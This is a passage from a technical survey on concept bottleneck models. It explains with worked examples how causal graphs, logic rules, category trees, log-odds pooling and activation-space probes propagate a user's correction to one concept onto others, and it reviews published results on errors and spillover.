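| Dataset | Arrows in the true graph | Wrong in a standard CBM | Wrong after the algorithm | Wrong after the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
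| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins in cells) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (severe weather) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The language model helped greatly with Sachs and not at all with Hailfinder, probably because it receives only the links whose direction the algorithm left open and so can't restore a link that the algorithm missed. De Felice and colleagues also report a distance that weights some errors more heavily than others. By this measure, the errors averaged 0.2 each on Sachs and 0.5 on Hailfinder before the language model was used. This would fit an algorithm that had found the right links in Sachs without their directions, but had missed or invented links in Hailfinder.

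These results may overstate the language model's ability, because all five networks are in the published literature and its training data may have described them. The results on Insurance and Hailfinder are perhaps a better guide to how it would perform on a new graph.

De Felice and colleagues then corrected concepts level by level from the top of the graph down, and measured accuracy on everything below. In the resulting curves, C2BM improved more with fewer corrections than standard CBMs and the SCBM did. They credit this both to corrections spreading to downstream concepts and to corrections not changing other concepts through spurious correlations. The curves support the first explanation better than the second, because downstream accuracy doesn't isolate changes in concepts that a correction should have left alone.

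### Links that experts choose

A designer who already knows how the concepts relate can skip the discovery stage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents CREAM, a model in which an expert decides which concepts may influence which others and which may influence the label. The network keeps only those connections. In a clothing dataset, for example, "clothes" leads to "tops", which leads to "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt".

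CREAM also allows links that run both ways. Kalampalikis and colleagues use them in their graph for the bird photographs to connect the colours of different body parts, because they know that the colours go together but don't know that one causes another. For mutually exclusive concepts such as "clothes" and "goods", CREAM uses a softmax, a formula that turns a group of logits into probabilities adding up to 1, so raising one probability lowers the others. An acyclic graph can't do this in both directions. If an arrow runs from "goods" to "clothes", setting "goods" to 1 can switch "clothes" off, but setting "clothes" to 1 doesn't change "goods".

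An ordinary correction in CREAM changes only the concept's value. This doesn't affect the concept's children, because CREAM computes them from its latent number. Propagating the correction is optional, and requires the model to calculate backwards from the user's value to the latent number that would have produced it.

Suppose that "goods" has a logit of 1 and "clothes" has a logit of 0, which gives "clothes" a probability of 0.27. The user raises it to 0.95. The logit that "clothes" now needs is

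ln(0.95 / 0.05) + 1 = 3.94.

If the logit is twice the latent number, the latent number must rise from 0 to 1.97. If that number feeds into "tops" with a weight of 0.5, the logit for "tops" rises by 0.99. In longer chains, the model repeats the calculation at each step.

Switching a concept off can fail. To lower "clothes" from 0.27 to 0.05, the latent number would have to be −0.97. Many networks don't allow negative values at this point, so CREAM replaces them with 0. But the number was already 0, so "tops" doesn't change. The user also can't set an exclusive concept to exactly 1, because that would need an infinite logit. Kalampalikis and colleagues leave it to future work to make this kind of propagation stable and reliable.

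The main tests of CREAM use corrections that don't propagate. On the clothing images with eight concepts, CREAM reached its best label accuracy after six corrections, because only six concepts feed the label. Needing fewer corrections is an advantage of a sparse graph, but it isn't evidence that spreading an edit helps. On the birds, CREAM predicted 86.8% of concepts correctly before any edits, compared with 80.9% for a standard CBM and 90.3% for an SCBM. The expert's links were better than no links but not as good as learned covariances, at least for prediction without edits.

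Kalampalikis and colleagues also tried C2BM on CelebA, with seven facial features as concepts and "smiling" as the label. Label accuracy barely changed over the first few corrections and improved only after more than five. Their graph for this task has arrows from features such as high cheekbones to smiling, although smiling lifts the cheeks. They say they use causality only as a guiding analogy. The direction of the arrows hardly matters for predicting a smile, but it would matter to someone asking what the face would look like if the person stopped smiling.

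### Rules and category trees

The arrows in a Causal CGM show which concepts influence which, but not how. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, replace the hidden calculation with logic rules. Their model, H-CMR, learns several rules for each concept. For each input, a network assigns every rule a probability, and the concept's value is the sum

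p(concept) = Σ p(rule k) × (1 if rule k holds, 0 if it doesn't).

A network might have two rules for "yellow crown". The simple rule requires a yellow body, and the stricter one requires a yellow body and no black cap. For a goldfinch, which has a black cap, a user corrects "yellow body" from 0 to 1. The simple rule now holds and the stricter one doesn't. If the stricter rule has a probability of 0.6 and the simple rule 0.4, the crown's value becomes 0.4. But these probabilities also depend on body colour, so the correction can change them. If it raises the stricter rule's probability to 0.9, the crown's value is only 0.1. For a warbler without a black cap, the same correction makes both rules hold, so the value is 1 whatever the probabilities are.

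H-CMR rounds each parent to 0 or 1 before it applies the rules. Unlike in an SCBM, confirming a concept that already had a probability of 0.6 therefore does not change the concepts that depend on it. The drawback is that a real change in confidence, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.55, also has no effect on other concepts.

The model prevents loops by learning an order for the concepts and allowing each one to appear only in the rules for later ones. Experts can forbid a link, require one, or write a rule themselves. On four image datasets, corrections improved concept accuracy about as much as in an SCBM or a Causal CGM, and sometimes more. Debot and colleagues stress that H-CMR doesn't try to learn causes. Its rules make it easy to trace a questionable change, but a hypothetical change that follows them may still be wrong.

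Links between categories and subcategories are safer, because they hold by definition. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) uses such links without training a graph. It starts from an existing model that places images and words in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits category trees, which have more branches at every level. Each concept has a cone pointing outwards, which is wide for general concepts near the centre and narrow for specific ones further out.

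When a user switches off "animal", the model also switches off every concept inside its cone, such as "dog". The cutoff for counting as inside the cone varies with the parent concept's distance from the centre. The researchers fitted this cutoff to 10,000 pairs from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The fit is fairly loose (a correlation of 0.73), so the model will sometimes switch off a concept that doesn't belong to the category. The method only applies when a user switches off a general concept. It has no step for switching on "animal" when a user switches on "dog", which the definition also requires.

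With manual corrections, the hyperbolic model changed 19% more wrong predictions into right ones than a comparable model in flat space. Propagation may not explain the whole difference, because the two models also score concepts differently before any edit. Uyterlinde and colleagues added WordNet's categories to the flat model, which made no measurable difference, but only 101 of the 613 concepts in one dataset appear in WordNet.

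The cones don't guarantee consistency before an edit either. On photographs of scenes, when a specific concept was active, its parent was active 84% of the time at the loosest setting and 17% at the strictest. For the flat model, the figures were 63% and 8%. Uyterlinde and colleagues also point out that bird features such as a spotted wing don't form categories and subcategories. The method therefore doesn't help with the yellow body and the yellow crown.

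### Missing, extra and reversed arrows

The earlier example of smoking, bronchitis and cough can show how a wrong arrow affects an edit. In a hypothetical group of patients, 30% smoke. Bronchitis affects 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. A cough affects 80% of patients with bronchitis and 10% of the rest. Overall, 32% have bronchitis and 32% have a cough. A user asks what would happen if an infection gave a patient bronchitis, and the model has no other information about the patient.

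| Graph | Smoking | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Correct graph | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| No arrow from bronchitis to cough | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Arrow from smoking to bronchitis reversed | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Extra arrow from smoking to cough | 0.30 | 0.80 |

A missing arrow stops the edit too early, so the cough and everything that depends on it keep their old values. The reversed arrow causes a collateral change, since catching an infection doesn't make anyone a smoker. Reversing the arrow between bronchitis and cough instead would leave the cough at 0.32, as if the arrow were missing. If the user then set "cough" to 1, the probability of bronchitis would change when it shouldn't.

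With enough representative data, the extra arrow does no harm here, because the trained model gives smoking no effect on the probability of a cough once bronchitis is taken into account. Misleading data can make the arrow harmful. Suppose that staff at the clinic that supplied the data recorded a cough for every smoker, whether or not the patient had one. If a user asks what would happen if a patient took up smoking, the correct probability of a cough is 0.52, but the model with the extra arrow gives 1. Without the arrow, the model gives 0.65, which is closer but still wrong because the false records also distort the link from bronchitis to cough.

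Dominici and colleagues' experiment with drawn shapes contains reversed arrows of this kind. They built the data so that a heart on the right is always large and a heart at the top is always red. Shape therefore helps determine size. But the model that learned its own graph learned an arrow from size to shape, and another from shape to colour. If a user asks what the picture would look like with a smaller object, this model may change a heart into a square and then change its colour. Its accuracy before any edit was 99.4%, the same as that of a model using the correct graph.

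High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the arrows are right. De Felice and colleagues prove that a C2BM can approximate any function regardless of its graph, and in their tests it predicted the label about equally well with the true graph and the recovered one. A bad graph sometimes lowers accuracy. When Kalampalikis and colleagues gave a Causal CGM an expert's graph for the clothing images, it classified 90.7% correctly. With a graph from a discovery algorithm, it classified 68.8% correctly, and accuracy varied widely between training runs. On CelebA, accuracy was almost the same with either kind of graph.

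### Correcting an effect

So far the edit to bronchitis has been a hypothetical change. Now suppose a doctor hears the patient cough and corrects "cough" to 1. A cough is evidence of bronchitis, and therefore of smoking. Conditioning on the cough raises the probability of bronchitis from 0.32 to 0.79 and that of smoking from 0.30 to 0.48. A Causal CGM or C2BM with the correct graph would change neither probability.

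This happens because the model predicts smoking first, then bronchitis, then the cough, and passes no information back from later concepts to earlier ones. The latent vectors don't change either, because the encoder computes them from the photograph alone. Dominici and colleagues describe the abduction step of a counterfactual as finding latent values that fit the concepts the user has observed. But their formula for this step uses only the photograph, so correcting a concept doesn't change the result.

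They present this as a strength, writing that "intervening upon an effect does not alter the cause". That is right for a hypothetical change. They also advise users who want to improve the prediction for one concept to correct only its ancestors, because correcting anything else has no impact on it. That is true in their model, but it is odd advice for a doctor. A doctor who followed it to predict bronchitis would ask about the patient's smoking and ignore the cough, even though the cough is stronger evidence.

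The problem is most serious when the label is itself a cause. De Felice and colleagues object to standard CBMs that use "cough" to predict lung cancer, because a user might conclude that suppressing the cough would lower the risk. A causal graph prevents this misunderstanding because its arrow runs from cancer to cough. But correcting "cough" then no longer affects the prediction for cancer, even though a cough is a reason to suspect it. Their test on the Asia network avoids this problem because its label, shortness of breath, is an effect of the diseases in the graph.

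If the arrow instead runs from cough to bronchitis, correcting the cough updates bronchitis, but correcting bronchitis no longer updates the cough. Two-way links like those in CREAM can carry corrections in both directions, but they also carry hypothetical changes both ways, so giving the patient cough medicine would seem to treat the bronchitis.

A better solution is to keep the causal arrows and use them differently for the two kinds of edit. For a hypothetical change, the model applies the do-operator. For a correction, it can use importance sampling, as the autoregressive CBM does, and draw lists of concept values from the top of the graph down. In the cough example, this would correctly raise the probability of bronchitis to 0.79.

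This requires a model that samples its concepts instead of computing a single value for each. Debot and colleagues mention sampling as an alternative to rounding in H-CMR, so the change need not be large. Sampling takes more computing time, especially when the corrected value had a very low probability under the model, because few of the sampled lists then match it.

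## Weighing the propagated change against the input

Suppose a model assigns "yellow fingers" a probability of 0.2 based on a photograph of a patient's hands. The user then corrects "smoking" to 1. In the earlier example, 80% of smokers have yellow fingers, so the causal graph now gives "yellow fingers" a probability of 0.8. The model needs a rule for how far the edit should override the photograph.

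A Causal CGM balances the propagated change against the input inside a trained network, where the user can't see how it's done. The causal neural probabilistic circuit (CNPC), in which Chen and Zhao express corrections with the do-operator, uses a single weight between 0 and 1 to set how much its circuit counts relative to its neural network. The neural network predicts each concept from the photograph. The circuit encodes the causal graph and calculates how common each combination of concepts would be after the edit.

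### Why the exact answer is unavailable

To predict a label after an edit, the model needs the probability of every combination of concepts, c, given both the photograph x and the edit. If P_do stands for probabilities after the edit, Bayes' rule gives

P_do(c | x) ∝ P_do(c) × P_do(x | c),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The circuit supplies the first factor. The second is the probability of this exact photograph, given the concepts, in a world where someone has made the edit. Neither part of the model can calculate that.

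One simple case avoids the problem. If the concepts are the photograph's only causes, editing a concept doesn't change how concepts produce photographs, so P_do(x | c) equals P(x | c). By Bayes' rule again, P(x | c) is proportional to P(c | x) / P(c), and so

P_do(c | x) ∝ P(c | x) × P_do(c) / P(c).

The network supplies P(c | x), and the other terms in the ratio formula come from the circuit. This formula cancelled the evidence about smoking when the user corrected "yellow fingers".

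The simple case fails if the photograph has another cause that is linked to the edited concept. Suppose one hospital has more smokers than the others and an old camera that takes grainy pictures. Grainy pictures are then more common among smokers, but making a patient smoke wouldn't move the patient to that hospital. The simple case also fails if the photograph causes a concept, as it does for "attractive" in CelebA.

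In such cases the model would need the probability of each photograph after an edit. Chen and Zhao point out that they have no photographs from after an intervention to train an image generator on, and that many powerful generators can produce samples but can't calculate their probabilities.

### Turning the graph into a circuit

The circuit is a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications. For the graph in which smoking (s) causes yellow fingers (y) and lung cancer (l), it calculates

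Σ P(s) λ_s × [Σ P(y | s) λ_y] × [Σ P(l | s) λ_l],

where each sum runs over the two values of one concept. Each λ is a switch, which keeps a value in the sum if it is 1 and removes it if it is 0. To find the probability that a patient has both yellow fingers and cancer, we switch off "no yellow fingers" and "no cancer", which leaves 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.049. Dividing this by 0.31, the probability of yellow fingers, gives the familiar 0.159 for a patient whose fingers are yellow.

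For a do-intervention on yellow fingers, we also replace every P(y | s) with 1. The bracket for fingers then equals 1 for both smokers and non-smokers, and the result is 0.074, as we found earlier for dyed fingers. We can therefore use the same circuit to condition or intervene, and each calculation takes time proportional to the circuit's size. But that size can grow exponentially for complicated graphs.

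### Averaging log-odds

Chen and Zhao combine two distributions over the concepts. The first is the network's prediction with the corrected concept set to its true value. It uses the photograph but doesn't propagate the edit. The second is the circuit's distribution after the edit, which propagates the edit but is the same for every photograph. With a graph weight of α, the combined distribution is

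P_image(c | x)^(1−α) × P_graph(c)^α / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Heskes, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, derived this rule for combining several networks, using the weights to represent each one's reliability. The result is the distribution closest to the two sources, on a weighted average of a standard measure of distance called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

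The rule is simpler for a single untouched yes/no concept. The log-odds of a probability p are its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). Raising both p and 1 − p to a power multiplies the log-odds by that power, and multiplying two distributions adds their log-odds. So the combined log-odds are

(1 − α) × (image log-odds) + α × (graph log-odds).

The photograph's 0.2 has log-odds of −1.39 and the graph's 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39.

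| Graph weight α | Combined log-odds | Probability of yellow fingers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | −0.55 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.80 |

With several untouched concepts, the rule applies to whole combinations, and averaging each concept's log-odds separately can give the wrong answer. Suppose the model also has the concept "yellow nails". The network predicts yellow fingers and yellow nails independently, with probability 0.2 each. The graph gives each a probability of 0.8, with a probability of 0.76 that both are yellow and 0.16 that neither is. With equal weights, applying the rule to combinations gives each concept a probability of 0.39, while averaging separately gives 0.50. The combined result is lower because the network's two low predictions count as separate evidence, although the two concepts are nearly the same fact according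 to the graph.

### What the weighted average leaves out

Whether averaging log-odds is correct depends on where the two numbers come from. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that it is correct if, for example, both sources report the same evidence. If they have independent evidence and started from the same base rate, we should multiply their odds and divide once by the odds of the base rate, because the product counts it twice.

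The smoking example fits the second description if the photograph shows only the hands. Before the correction, 31% of patients had yellow fingers, or odds of 0.45. The photograph gives odds of 0.25 and the patient's smoking gives odds of 4. The combined odds are 0.25 × 4 / 0.45 = 2.2, or a probability of 0.69. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to adapt a prediction to a population with a different base rate.

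The CNPC's rule doesn't use the 31% base rate, but the right answer depends on it. If the base rate were 20%, the photograph's 0.2 would carry no information about the fingers, and the right answer would be 0.8. If it were 80%, the correction would carry no information, and the right answer would be 0.2. With a weight of 0.3, the CNPC returns 0.36 at all three base rates. Averaging also prevents the two sources from reinforcing each other. If the photograph and the graph both give 0.8, the CNPC returns 0.8 whatever the weight, while the exact answer at the 31% base rate is 0.97.

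A more serious consequence is that an edit can change the predicted probabilities of concepts it doesn't causally affect. The CNPC uses the circuit's distribution over the concepts only after an edit. Suppose a photograph of a patient's face gives "smoking" a probability of 0.05, and the user asks what would happen if someone dyed the patient's fingers. Dye has no effect on smoking, so the graph leaves "smoking" at the population rate of 0.30. But in a model with only these two concepts, averaging the log-odds with a weight of 0.3 on the graph's value raises "smoking" from 0.05 to 0.09, and a weight of 0.9 raises it to 0.26. This collateral change occurs even though the graph is correct and the circuit has applied the do-operator correctly. Chen and Zhao's top-down corrections would mostly miss it.

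### When the bound favours propagation

Chen and Zhao prove an upper limit on the CNPC's average error in predicting the label after an edit. They measure each error as a KL divergence from the true distribution, which is 0 when the two match. The limit is the sum of three parts:

- (1 − α) times the network's error on the concepts
- α times the graph's error on the concepts
- the error in predicting the label from the true concepts.

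Without propagation, α is 0 and the second part disappears. Propagation therefore lowers the limit if the graph's distribution is closer to the truth than the network's. This is most likely when the network is unreliable or when the edited concept almost determines the others.

This compares upper limits, so the actual errors may be in a different order. The limit also can't explain why a mixture would be best, because it is linear in α and is therefore always lowest at α = 0 or α = 1 (unless the two errors are equal).

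The missing part is the reduction in error that comes from disagreement, which Heskes includes and calls "ambiguity". Suppose the true probability is 0.5, the network gives 0.2 and the graph gives 0.8. Each has an error of 0.22, so the limit for the concept is 0.22 at every weight. But with equal weights, the combined prediction is 0.5, which has an error of 0. Mixing can therefore help even when the graph is worse than the network, provided one prediction is too high and the other is too low.

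### The best weight in tests

Chen and Zhao varied the weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on two datasets. The first contains pairs of handwritten digits, with the two digits as concepts and their sum as the label. The second is CelebA, with five facial features as concepts and each combination of features as a label. They used ordinary images, images with small pixel changes calculated to mislead the network (an adversarial attack), and images turned upside down. The table shows the weight that gave the highest label accuracy.

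| Test | Ordinary images | Adversarial attack | Upside-down images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one of two corrected | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Faces, two of five corrected | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Faces, four of five corrected | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

On ordinary images, giving the graph some weight was better than giving it none, even though the network was already accurate. Under attack, the network's predictions were worse but still worth including. On upside-down images, accuracy kept rising as the graph's weight increased, so it was best to ignore the photograph. That makes sense because turning the images had cut the network's accuracy on the digits from over 92% to below 20%, and on the facial features from over 85% to about 50%, roughly what guessing would achieve on balanced yes/no concepts.

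In their main tests, Chen and Zhao chose the weight for ordinary images using a separate set of ordinary images, and fixed the weight at 0.9 for all altered images. The CNPC's large lead over other models on altered images therefore depends partly on knowing that the images were altered, which a hospital with a faulty scanner may not know.

### True exceptions

The digit data show what a fixed weight does to unusual cases. Chen and Zhao generated the pairs so that the second digit is one higher than the first 80% of the time (with 0 following 9). The other nine digits share the remaining 20%, or about 2.2% each. Suppose the user corrects the first digit to 3, and the second digit really is a 7. The graph considers a 4 to be 36 times as likely as a 7. To keep the 7, the network must favour it over 4 by more than

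36^(α / (1 − α)) to 1.

The ratio is about 5 to 1 with a weight of 0.3, 36 to 1 with a weight of 0.5, and about 100 trillion to 1 with a weight of 0.9. At 0.9, the CNPC would almost always answer 4, however clear the handwriting.

The correct threshold is 36 to 1 if the network reads the second digit without using the first, since every second digit is equally common overall. A weight of 0.3 sets a more lenient threshold but did best on ordinary images. This may be because the network receives both digits together and has already learned part of the pattern, so a larger weight would count that part twice.

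A higher weight can raise average accuracy while causing new errors. For example, it might fix 50 misread digits that follow the pattern but make the model misread 20 exceptions that it had read correctly. Exceptions, such as the smoker with clean fingers or the yellow goldfinch with a black cap, may be the cases that matter most to a user.

Exceptions that never occur in the training data are handled even worse. If no bird in the data has a yellow body and a black cap, the circuit's estimate for that combination can be exactly 0. The combined probability is then 0 at any weight above 0, even if the cap is plainly visible. Heskes mentions this drawback of multiplying probabilities and says it matters only when someone has estimated them carelessly. Giving unseen combinations a small probability would prevent the zeros.

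Park's hidden-class model doesn't need a weight, because it learns the links between concepts together with the evidence from the photograph. Within each class, the model adds a fixed amount for the class's typical profile to the photograph's logit for the concept. If a clear black cap gives "yellow crown" a logit of −5 and the class of yellow birds adds 2, the total is −3, a probability of 0.05. Correcting the body to yellow therefore can't turn the cap yellow. But this protection depends on the network reading the photograph correctly. The CNPC's graph distribution doesn't depend on the photograph, so it still works when the photograph is upside down.

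### Choosing a weight for each case

Chen and Zhao suggest, as future work, setting the graph weight separately for each input, with a larger weight for images that a detection score marks as unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that such scores would work. The scores measure whether an image has unusual features or leaves the network unsure of the label, and neither is the same as coming from a different source. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs from its features. Detection scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs.

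Both kinds of mistake would harm the CNPC. An upside-down 6 looks like an ordinary 9, so the score might not flag it, and the network's confident mistake would keep its full influence. The score might also flag a goldfinch as unusual because yellow birds rarely have black caps. That would increase the graph's weight when the photograph should outweigh it.

A useful weight depends on how wrong each source is about the case at hand. In *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved that when classifiers' scores are combined in a weighted sum, choosing the weights for each case gives an upper limit on error at least as good as that of fixed weights. This holds if each source's weight averages out to its fixed weight and tends to fall as the source's error rises. They also found that a common measure of uncertainty didn't track errors well enough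 without extra training.

The photograph's weight should depend partly on how much it reveals about the concept. Cao and Fleet (2014), in *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion*, weight each source by how much its training data has reduced its uncertainty at a given input. A source whose uncertainty hasn't fallen gets a weight of 0. On all three of their datasets, the weighted product beat the plain product, which overconfident sources had misled. By analogy, a photograph that doesn't show the hands would leave "yellow fingers" at its base rate and get no weight for that concept. The same photograph might be very informative about another concept, but the CNPC has only one weight for all concepts. Cao and Fleet also warn that a large reduction in uncertainty doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction.

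Reliability is harder to learn. In *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce a separate reliability weight for each source of medical data, such as a chest x-ray or laboratory results. The weights improved some predictions when sources were missing. But when they corrupted the data in ways the network hadn't seen in training, the weights responded differently across sources and failed under severe corruption. Training had rewarded correct final predictions, which doesn't require the weights to measure data quality.

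After the correction to 3, the graph assigns the same 80% probability to a second digit of 4 whether the case is ordinary or an exception, so the probability doesn't indicate when the graph is wrong. Only the photograph, another concept or the user can show that a case is an exception.

The right weight also depends on what the edit means. Suppose the photograph clearly shows clean fingers. If the user corrects "smoking" to 1, "yellow fingers" should stay near 0, because the patient is a smoker with clean fingers. If the patient doesn't smoke and the user asks what their fingers would look like if they did, the photograph doesn't show the situation the user is asking about. Using the earlier rules for yellow fingers, the three-step procedure for counterfactuals gives "yellow fingers" a value of 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78. The graph weight should therefore be near 0 for the correction and near 1 for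 the hypothetical change, even though the photograph, the graph and the edited value are the same in both cases.

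## Edits in the hidden layers of ordinary networks

The methods described so far rely on a network that stores a separate value for each concept. In the hidden layers of an ordinary image classifier, the same activations carry information about smoking, yellow fingers and other things in the photograph. Changing those activations to edit "smoking" may therefore also change "yellow fingers", even though no one has estimated a covariance between the two concepts or linked them in a causal graph.

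### What happens to the concepts a user leaves alone

The probe-guided edit of Laguna and colleagues replaces the activations z with the z′ that minimises

λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′).

This balances the mismatch between the probe's readings and the requested values c′ against the distance moved. Whether an edit can propagate depends on the values in c′ for concepts the user didn't mention.

In the experiments, the program fills c′ with the probe's predictions and then overwrites only the corrected concepts. If the probe gives "yellow fingers" a probability of 0.31 and the user corrects "smoking", the value for yellow fingers in c′ stays at 0.31. The search therefore penalizes any change to yellow fingers, up or down, but it can still make a small one if that keeps the activations closer to where they were. The strength of the penalty depends on λ, which Laguna and colleagues set to 0.8 without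 tuning it.

A higher λ better preserves the untouched concepts but makes the edited activations less like the originals. On synthetic data, the edited activations mostly stayed within the range of the originals when λ was 0.2, but many fell outside it at 0.4. At the default of 0.8, the later layers may well have received activations unlike any from training.

A probe's output can also match the requested values exactly while the edit has little or no effect on the rest of the network. On two collections of chest x-rays, correcting concepts in this way barely improved label predictions until Laguna and colleagues retrained the later layers on edited activations. Their editing tests score only the label, so they don't show how much the uncorrected concepts changed.

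### Two probes and the shortest step

A layer with two activations is enough to show where the movement comes from. Suppose the smoking probe has weights (1, 0) and the yellow-fingers probe has weights (0.6, 0.8). Each probe multiplies the activations by its weights and adds up the results to get a logit. The table shows what four steps do to the two readings.

| Change to the activations | Smoking | Yellow fingers | Length of the step |
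|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | +2 | +1.2 | 2 |
| (2, −1.5) | +2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | +1.2 | +2 | 2 |
| (0, 2.5) | 0 | +2 | 2.5 |

The shortest step that raises smoking by 2 also raises yellow fingers by 1.2. Keeping yellow fingers fixed requires a step that is a quarter longer. The method of Laguna and colleagues produces an edit between these two. If we use squared errors and squared distance, which let us solve the problem by hand, a λ of 0.8 raises smoking by 0.80 and yellow fingers by 0.32. A λ of 10 raises smoking by 1.74 and yellow fingers by 0.14.

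The 1.2 comes from the angle between the two probes and need not match how much smoking really stains fingers. The shortest step that raises yellow fingers by 2 also raises smoking by 1.2, so the spillover is the same in both directions. If the probes' weight vectors had different lengths, the two spillovers would differ in size, but neither could be zero unless the other was. A shortest step therefore can't reproduce a one-way causal link, in which making someone smoke yellows their fingers but dyeing their fingers doesn't make them smoke. A user can get that result by choosing the step (2, 0) to edit smoking and the step (0, 2.5) to edit yellow fingers, but the choice has to come from outside the network.

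### When the concepts outnumber the dimensions

A third probe, for glasses, has weights (0, 1). The step (2, −1.5), which kept the yellow fingers reading fixed, lowers the glasses reading by 1.5. The step (2, 0) keeps the glasses reading fixed but raises the yellow fingers reading. With only two activations, no step can raise the smoking reading and leave the other two unchanged.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that a network with more independent concepts than dimensions must represent some of them with overlapping directions, because a space with d dimensions holds at most d directions at right angles to one another. In their example, three independent concepts can be at right angles in three dimensions, but some must overlap when the network compresses them into two.

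The conclusion is right when concepts outnumber dimensions, but overlap alone doesn't prevent separate control. The smoking and yellow-fingers probes overlap, but the step (2, −1.5) still moves one without the other. Separate control is impossible only when one probe's weights are a combination of the others', as the glasses probe's are. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model, has 4,096 activations, far more than the few dozen concepts a user might want to protect.

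The more two probes overlap, the longer the step needed to change one probe's reading while holding the other's fixed. If the cosine between the probes is ρ, the step grows by a factor of 1 / √(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 for the cosine of 0.6 in the example and 3.2 for a cosine of 0.95. Longer steps are more likely to push activations outside their usual range.

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to steering, which means adding a concept's direction to a language model's activations while it writes. The method puts the dot products between all the directions into a table called the Gram matrix and multiplies the requested changes by its inverse. In the example, a request for +2 smoking and no change in yellow fingers becomes 3.125 times the smoking direction minus 1.875 times the yellow-fingers direction,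 which is (2, −1.5) again. A user who wants two related values to move together can request a change in both.

The test used a small Llama model, 200 questions about climate, and four values, including social justice and factual accuracy. Another language model judged whether each steered answer emphasized a value more than the unsteered answer did. A score of 50%, meaning the judge chose the steered answer half the time, indicates no change.

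| | Emphasised the chosen value more | Emphasised the other values more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Corrected steering | 56.8% | 42.9% |

Pan and colleagues report this as a rise in net effect (the difference between the two columns) from 5.9 to 14.0 points. Most of the rise comes from the second column, where ordinary steering was already close to 50%. The corrected answers put less emphasis on the other values than the unsteered answers did. If those values belonged under "must stay", this is a collateral change in the opposite direction, yet it raises the net effect as if it were an improvement.

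Steering harder wouldn't separate the values at the edited layer, because the spillover grows in proportion to the step. But the probabilities of the words the model writes may not change steadily. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model of text, most words' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as steering gets stronger, and that words unrelated to the target peak earlier. A test at a single strength could therefore miss a spillover that appears at another.

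### Three reasons a second concept moves

Spillover can happen because the concepts' directions overlap, because the probe learned something that is only correlated with the concept, or because later layers compute one concept from the other. Each cause produces different evidence.

| Why yellow fingers change after an edit to smoking | What we would observe |
|---|---|
| The smoking probe partly reads yellow fingers | The spillover goes away when we retrain the probe on people whose smoking and finger colour are unrelated |
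| The network stores the two concepts in overlapping directions | The spillover survives the retraining and is already present at the edited layer |
| Later layers compute yellow fingers from smoking | Yellow fingers stay put at the edited layer and change further on |

More than one of these can be true. A useful procedure is to retrain both probes on balanced data, make the edit while holding yellow fingers fixed, and then measure yellow fingers again in each later layer. If the measurement changes, the later layers caused the change.

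There is good evidence that directions pick up correlates of the concept they are meant to capture. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a steering vector built to make a language model favour correct answers. The vector instead favoured whichever answer already had the higher probability, even when that answer was wrong. Building the vector from data in which the correct answers were the less likely ones made it point in almost the opposite direction, so it apparently represented how likely an answer was rather than whether it was correct.

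One can also look for a correlate directly. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) plants an irrelevant topic direction and measures the cosine between it and the resulting steering vector. But one can't rely on the probe that guided the edit. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gradually made the edited concept depend on information that the edit was supposed to preserve. The true error rose from 0.011 to 0.206, while a classifier trained on the same activations indicated perfect success throughout.

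A formula in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) helps separate overlap from later computation. For a small step of size α along direction d, the change in another concept's reading φ is approximately

α · ∇φ(h)ᵀ d,

where ∇φ(h) lists how sensitive the reading is to each activation in h. If a linear probe takes the reading at the edited layer, this list is just the probe's weights, and the formula gives the overlap. If the probe takes the reading further on, the list also includes everything that the layers in between do.

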